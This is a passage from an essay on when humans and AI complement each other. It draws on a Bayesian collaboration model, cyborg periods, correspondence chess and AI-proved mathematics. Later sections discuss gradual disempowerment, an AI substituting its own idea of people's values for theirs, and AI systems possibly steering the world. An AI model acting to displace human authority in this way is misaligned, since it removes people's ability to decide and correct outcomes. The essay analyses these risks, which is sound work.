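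She may also catch a smaller proportion of the AI's mistakes as it improves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analyses seven clinical case studies and describes a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it. It also finds that a person and an AI can still do better together than either would alone, despite some uncritical trust, provided that they tend to make different mistakes.

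### When helping comes before replacing

Teams can fall short even when both partners have useful information. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to show one way this can happen. A person wants to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many injuries a closure would prevent. She and the AI each have clues, some of which are the same.

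An ideal reasoner would know which clues overlap, count each one once, and never do worse for having seen the AI's estimate. The person in the model instead treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own. Suppose one icy winter produced many of the crashes in Mara's file. If she concludes that the street is dangerous, and the AI agrees after reading the same records, she counts the winter twice when she takes its agreement as confirmation.

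The model describes the strength of each source by its precision, which is higher when the source's errors are typically smaller. Let p be the precision of what was known before either of them looked, h the precision of the person's information, a the precision of the AI's, and s the share of the AI's clues that she already has. The expected squared errors are:

- person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (p + a)
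- person with AI: 1 / T + 2sa / T², where T = p + h + a.

The term 2sa / T² is the error added when the person treats clues she shares with the AI as new. If p = h = 1 and s = 0.6, her expected error alone is 0.5. A weak AI with a = 0.2 raises it slightly, to 0.504, because it adds little new information and makes her overconfident in what she already knew. When a = 1, their error together is 0.467, compared with 0.5 for either alone. When a = 1.5, their error together falls to 0.433, but the AI alone would do better, with an error of 0.4.

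A useful partnership therefore exists only if the AI becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. The formulas in the paper give these limits when p and h are both 1:

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | The AI helps her if its precision is above | The AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
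| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% or more | no useful partnership | 1.00 |

More shared information narrows the range from both ends. When 75 per cent of the information is shared, the person should work alone until the AI is as good as she is, and then leave the work to the AI. A better AI doesn't necessarily solve this, because the shared proportion may stay much the same if the AI learns more from the same kinds of records.

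Mara can widen the range by finding out things the AI doesn't know. An afternoon at the crossing may add more to the estimate than another with the crash records, even if she learns fewer facts there. The AI could also help by telling her which of its evidence is missing from her file. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues point out that people who learned to handle shared evidence properly would remain useful alongside much stronger AIs.

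The prediction that the AI eventually does best alone depends on people continuing to make this mistake, and on the question having a true answer. There may be a true answer for the number of injuries, but not for how many hours of delay are worth accepting to prevent an injury.

### Cyborg periods

Kulveit and Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023) divides AI's progress relative to people into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, people and AI together outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI has overtaken people, whose contribution is negligible or even harmful. Different kinds of work could go through these periods at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never reach the AI period.

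Kulveit and Hadshar think that cyborg periods could be short but very important. During these periods, people working with AI would have more power than before and could still affect how AI develops, which they may be unable to do once AI is clearly stronger. Their 2023 essay placed AI safety research in the human period and programming in the cyborg period. Research has moved a long way since then, as OpenAI's use of research agents shows.

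It can be hard to tell which period an activity is in, because people and AI rarely work on it entirely alone. A comment on the essay suggests asking how best to split $1,000 between them. In the human period, all the money should go to people. In the cyborg period, some should go to each, and neither share would fall to zero even if its price changed tenfold. In the AI period, all the money should go to AI, and moving a dollar to people would make the result worse.

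This definition takes costs into account, which accuracy scores usually don't. If Mara improves the AI's forecasts slightly, but spending her salary on more computing would improve them further, forecasting has entered the AI period. According to the comment, people's preferences and feedback would remain a very valuable part of a system that serves them well even when AI is far stronger, but the writer wasn't sure whether such a system belongs in the cyborg period or the AI period.

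### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess players have days to choose each move, and the international federation allows them to use chess programs, known as engines. A player can always copy the engine's moves, so a person with an engine need not do worse than the engine alone, but this doesn't show that the person adds anything. She also has to copy the moves correctly, and at least one player in the 32nd world championship final lost a game by entering the wrong move.

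Edwards, who won that final, thinks people used to add a good deal to the engines' play. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time rated highest a line that won a pawn but led to a certain draw. He found a different move that led to a winning endgame, too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring his pieces to make an opponent advance a pawn one square, a plan he believed engines would not have found. But that game was a draw, and Edwards writes that newer engines have made it very hard to win at the highest level.

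The results support him on this. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from the wrongly entered move and the other from a player who seems to have abandoned nearly all his games. Apart from games like these, 120 games in the final produced only one ordinary win. Nickel's *Not all draws are the same* (2025) puts the share of draws in many tournaments at about 98 per cent. According to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), 54 per cent of the games in the current world final had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

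The draws show that whatever people add hardly ever changes the result. They don't prove that people add nothing. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so two strong teams would draw whether or not the people in them were contributing.

A better test would be to have a beginner copy an engine's moves in a tournament against correspondence chess masters with the same computing power. If the beginner scored as well as the masters, the masters' skill would no longer matter to the score. The games could start from unbalanced positions, as in some engine tournaments, so that better play would be more likely to affect the result.

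People still play chess, and Tani reports that entries for the preliminary stage of the world championship rose by about 23 per cent in 2026. A player who chooses a sharp opening because she enjoys it changes the game, even if an engine could have drawn it without her. But she can't change what counts as winning, so we can learn little from chess about work in which people also have to decide what they are trying to achieve.

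### What remains for people in mathematics

Mathematicians have more freedom to choose their goals. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture concerns rules that turn several numbers into several others using polynomials, which are sums of powers and products. If a certain measure of how the rule stretches space is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the rule is reversible near every point. The conjecture said that the rule must then be reversible as a whole.

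The counterexample is a rule with three inputs and three outputs. Both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) lead to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. A student can check this by hand in a few minutes. Finding the rule was harder, because about 1,300 equations had to hold at once and there were far fewer coefficients to adjust.

*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement of the counterexample credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with the work that led to the answer. If someone else had been working with the AI, the conjecture would still be false, but the AI might have spent that day on a different problem. In mathematics, a person can greatly affect which statements get settled without affecting whether they are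 true.

Choosing questions may not remain a human job. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, expects AI to propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) still considers human scientists better at telling important questions from merely manageable ones. Both could be right, since AI might propose many good conjectures while people decide which ones they care about.

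Computers already do much of the checking. Ramos and colleagues verified the counterexample with a proof-checking program, and others did so with a different program on the day of the announcement. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Yates (2026) describes the proof in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, another proof-checking language. McBurnett (2026) adds in *After the heroes* that no person has read it through, and that the communities maintaining Lean and its mathematical library certified it within a day. People still need to confirm that the program checked the statement they meant, but this is a much smaller task than checking the proof.

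Understanding is harder to delegate to AI. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. That seems too strict, because the computer check gives mathematicians excellent reason to believe the theorem. But those who wanted to know why it holds don't know yet.

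*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), shows what supplying an explanation involves. Tao starts from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial, with the product of the other two as the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. He then restricts the inputs so that the multiplication is reversible near each point and the space of inputs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One step still seemed to him a "miracle", and he writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

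This work involved AI too, since Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that he expects explaining results, publishing them and absorbing them into the field to become bottlenecks as AI produces more proofs. An AI could write the explanations, and might soon write better ones than people do. But mathematicians understand a theorem only once they have followed an explanation themselves, so they cannot delegate that step to AI.

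### Accuracy and authority over ends

Someone who can't improve a forecast can still decide what it is used for. Suppose an agent estimates the effects of every option for Mara's street better than she could, and any change she made to its figures would make them worse. By the spending definition, forecasting has entered the AI period. She can still tell the agent that preventing an injury is worth 5,000 hours of delay, and on the figures used earlier it will recommend closing the street during school hours. If she says 15,000, it will recommend closing it all day.

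The reverse can also happen, when a person improves accuracy but has no authority over ends. Tomas might catch twenty misread maps a year and make the forecasts much more accurate, but have no say in the value of an injury, which the mayor's office sets.

The meta-analyses measure only the first of these. Vaccaro and colleagues included an experiment only if it had a numerical measure of performance, so somebody had already decided what counted as doing well. A shortfall of 0.35 may be a good reason to let an AI read scans or forecast traffic without help, but it is not a reason to let the AI decide how to weigh injuries against delays.

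We may be able to treat even this as a question of accuracy. An AI might predict, better than Mara or the council, which trade-off the residents would choose if they had a month to think about it. If so, Mara would lose her authority over the trade-off, but the residents could keep theirs. We could test whether they do by imagining the same AI in a town whose residents care much more about quiet streets, where its recommendations should change to match. The residents would also need some way to correct a wrong prediction, such as a vote, because otherwise the AI could replace their values with its own idea of them.

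### Competition and the human share

People may lose this authority even if they want to keep it. Suppose two consultancies assess streets for councils. In one, an analyst sets the priorities after talking to residents, which takes a month and costs £4,000. In the other, an AI agent infers the priorities from old reports and delivers overnight for £50. If councils can't easily see the difference, the first firm must copy the second or lose its contracts. People then decide less, although neither the firms nor the councils intended this.

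Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to whole societies in their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread through people. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. This could happen without any AI seizing power. The changes can also reinforce each other, for instance if a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies writes laws that favor them.

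People can have influence without being useful. Retired people own property and vote, and shareholders don't have to work at the company. Loyal AI advisers might help people protect these rights better than they do now, because an adviser could read every bill and warn them early. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the rights depend on institutions that have needed people's cooperation. An adviser can tell someone that her vote is losing its effect but may not be able to do much about it.

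A more practical reply is that rules can protect a human role if they apply to everyone. If every council required a named person to set the priorities after hearing from residents, the first consultancy would no longer be at a disadvantage. The rule would not have to ban the cheaper method altogether, because agents could still do the forecasting. This works less well between countries, where no council has authority over the competitors. The named person could also end up signing priorities that the agent suggested.

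The essay *The Choice Transition* offers one reason competition has so far left so much room for human values. A company can put some of its owners' and employees' values ahead of profit because its rivals need time to expand and also employ people with consciences. Companies run by AI might have neither limitation. But the essay also suggests that highly competitive AI systems would probably still act for people, who could eventually agree to restrain them.

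*The Choice Transition* argues that people are not now in charge of where the world is going, although the argument about disempowerment can make it sound as though they are. People are good at steering small and medium-sized projects, such as constructing a building or running a vaccination campaign. Over decades, though, much of what happens is the unplanned result of markets, rivalry between states and the spread of ideas. For example, many individual decisions to buy meat have produced factory farms that many people find repugnant. The essay attributes this lack of control partly to poor foresight and partly to how little people coordinate or plan for the distant future.

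A swap test on this scale would change what a whole population wanted and see how different the next fifty years would be. If they would be much the same, people have less control for AI to displace than it seems, and AI has more room to increase that control. Better forecasts could show people where their choices are leading, and AI negotiators could work out agreements that would take people too long to reach. *The Choice Transition* uses its title for the point at which someone can steer well enough to decide which new forces shape the world, and argues that this change would probably be permanent.

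The essay leaves open who that someone would be. It could be a well-informed democracy, a dictator, a group of AI systems, or a "blended" agent such as a government in which AI does the planning and people make some of the judgements, or it might be nobody. A commenter on the essay objects that lasting control would require managing every kind of competition for ever, including competition within the group doing the steering. If that is impossible, people and AI could both keep making many choices without either choosing the overall direction.
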